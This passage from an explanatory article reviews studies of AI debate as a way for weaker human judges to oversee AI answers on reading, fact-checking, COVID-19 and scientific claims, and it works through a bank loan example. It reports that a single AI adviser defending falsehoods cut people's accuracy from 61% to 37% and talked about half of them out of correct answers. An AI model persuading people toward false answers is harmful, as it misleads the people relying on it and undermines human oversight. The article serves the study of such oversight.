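| 2023, human debaters | A story the judge couldn't read | 84% | 74% |
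| 2023, AI debaters | A story the judge couldn't read | 78% | 80% |
| 2025, AI debaters | Reference sources | 70% | 60% |
| 2026, AI debaters | Only their general knowledge | 58% | 49% |

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters could quote from the story to support their case. Debate helped when the debaters were people, but not when they were AIs. The AIs quoted less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. They were also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made a single AI adviser less dangerous. Newer models are probably better at both quoting and arguing for wrong answers, so this result may not hold for them.

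In a survey for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotes, and 12 found debates easier to judge than a single adviser. A quote gives judges information from a text they can't read, and an opponent can supply the passage that a misleading quote leaves out.

The results are weaker without that kind of advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which short debates didn't help people with hard reading questions, and debate didn't consistently beat answering directly when the debaters had no extra information. The fact-checking study also included a short debate, in which raters saw two full AI outputs arguing for opposite labels. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for raters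 with no help. They could search the web, so the debaters knew little that the raters couldn't find out. They also had twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

### Debates about contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 with 34 people who held mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims before and after either a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with one copy. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the conversation. Debate's advantage was 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

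The single adviser had two strong effects that its average doesn't show. People's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when it defended the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up after the adviser argued against it.

A deployed AI is usually right much more than half the time, which changes the comparison. Suppose the bank's AI is right on 80 of 100 applications, and that officers respond as these participants did and judge debates equally well whether the AI's answer is right or wrong.

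| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 20 | 7 or 8 | 14 |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 13 | 24 |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 75 | 70 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.7 | 1.1 |

With an AI this accurate, the single adviser leads to more correct decisions, even though debate catches nearly twice as many errors. Debate would be better if a missed error were more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Once the officers knew the adviser was usually right, they would probably trust it more and catch even fewer of its errors.

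Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of ten scientific and technical topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because people in the debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. A debate that only made them doubt their false beliefs would have brought them most of the way to 50%. Their final score is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point gap between the groups could also be due to chance. The percentages imply that the groups had only about 92 and 80 people.

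Combining several people's judgments seemed to help. When groups voted after reading a debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before reading it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further. Among everyone who read a debate, whether or not they then discussed it, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. A bank could accept the confident judgments, but it would have to send most cases to another officer.

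### Debating only the disputed answers

In all of these debates, as in the experiment with dissenting explanations of hotel reviews, every answer drew an objection, so an objection did not indicate that the answer was wrong. The debates are also slow, with each session in the COVID-19 study taking about 11 minutes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a more flexible format in which one AI proposes an answer and a critic can agree or disagree. The study used this format mainly to produce training signals for AI, but a bank could adapt it by sending officers only the applications where the critic disagrees with the proposed answer. The officers would then have time to check the evidence behind each objection. They would still miss any error that the critic shared, and the second hotel-review model shared most of the first one's errors.
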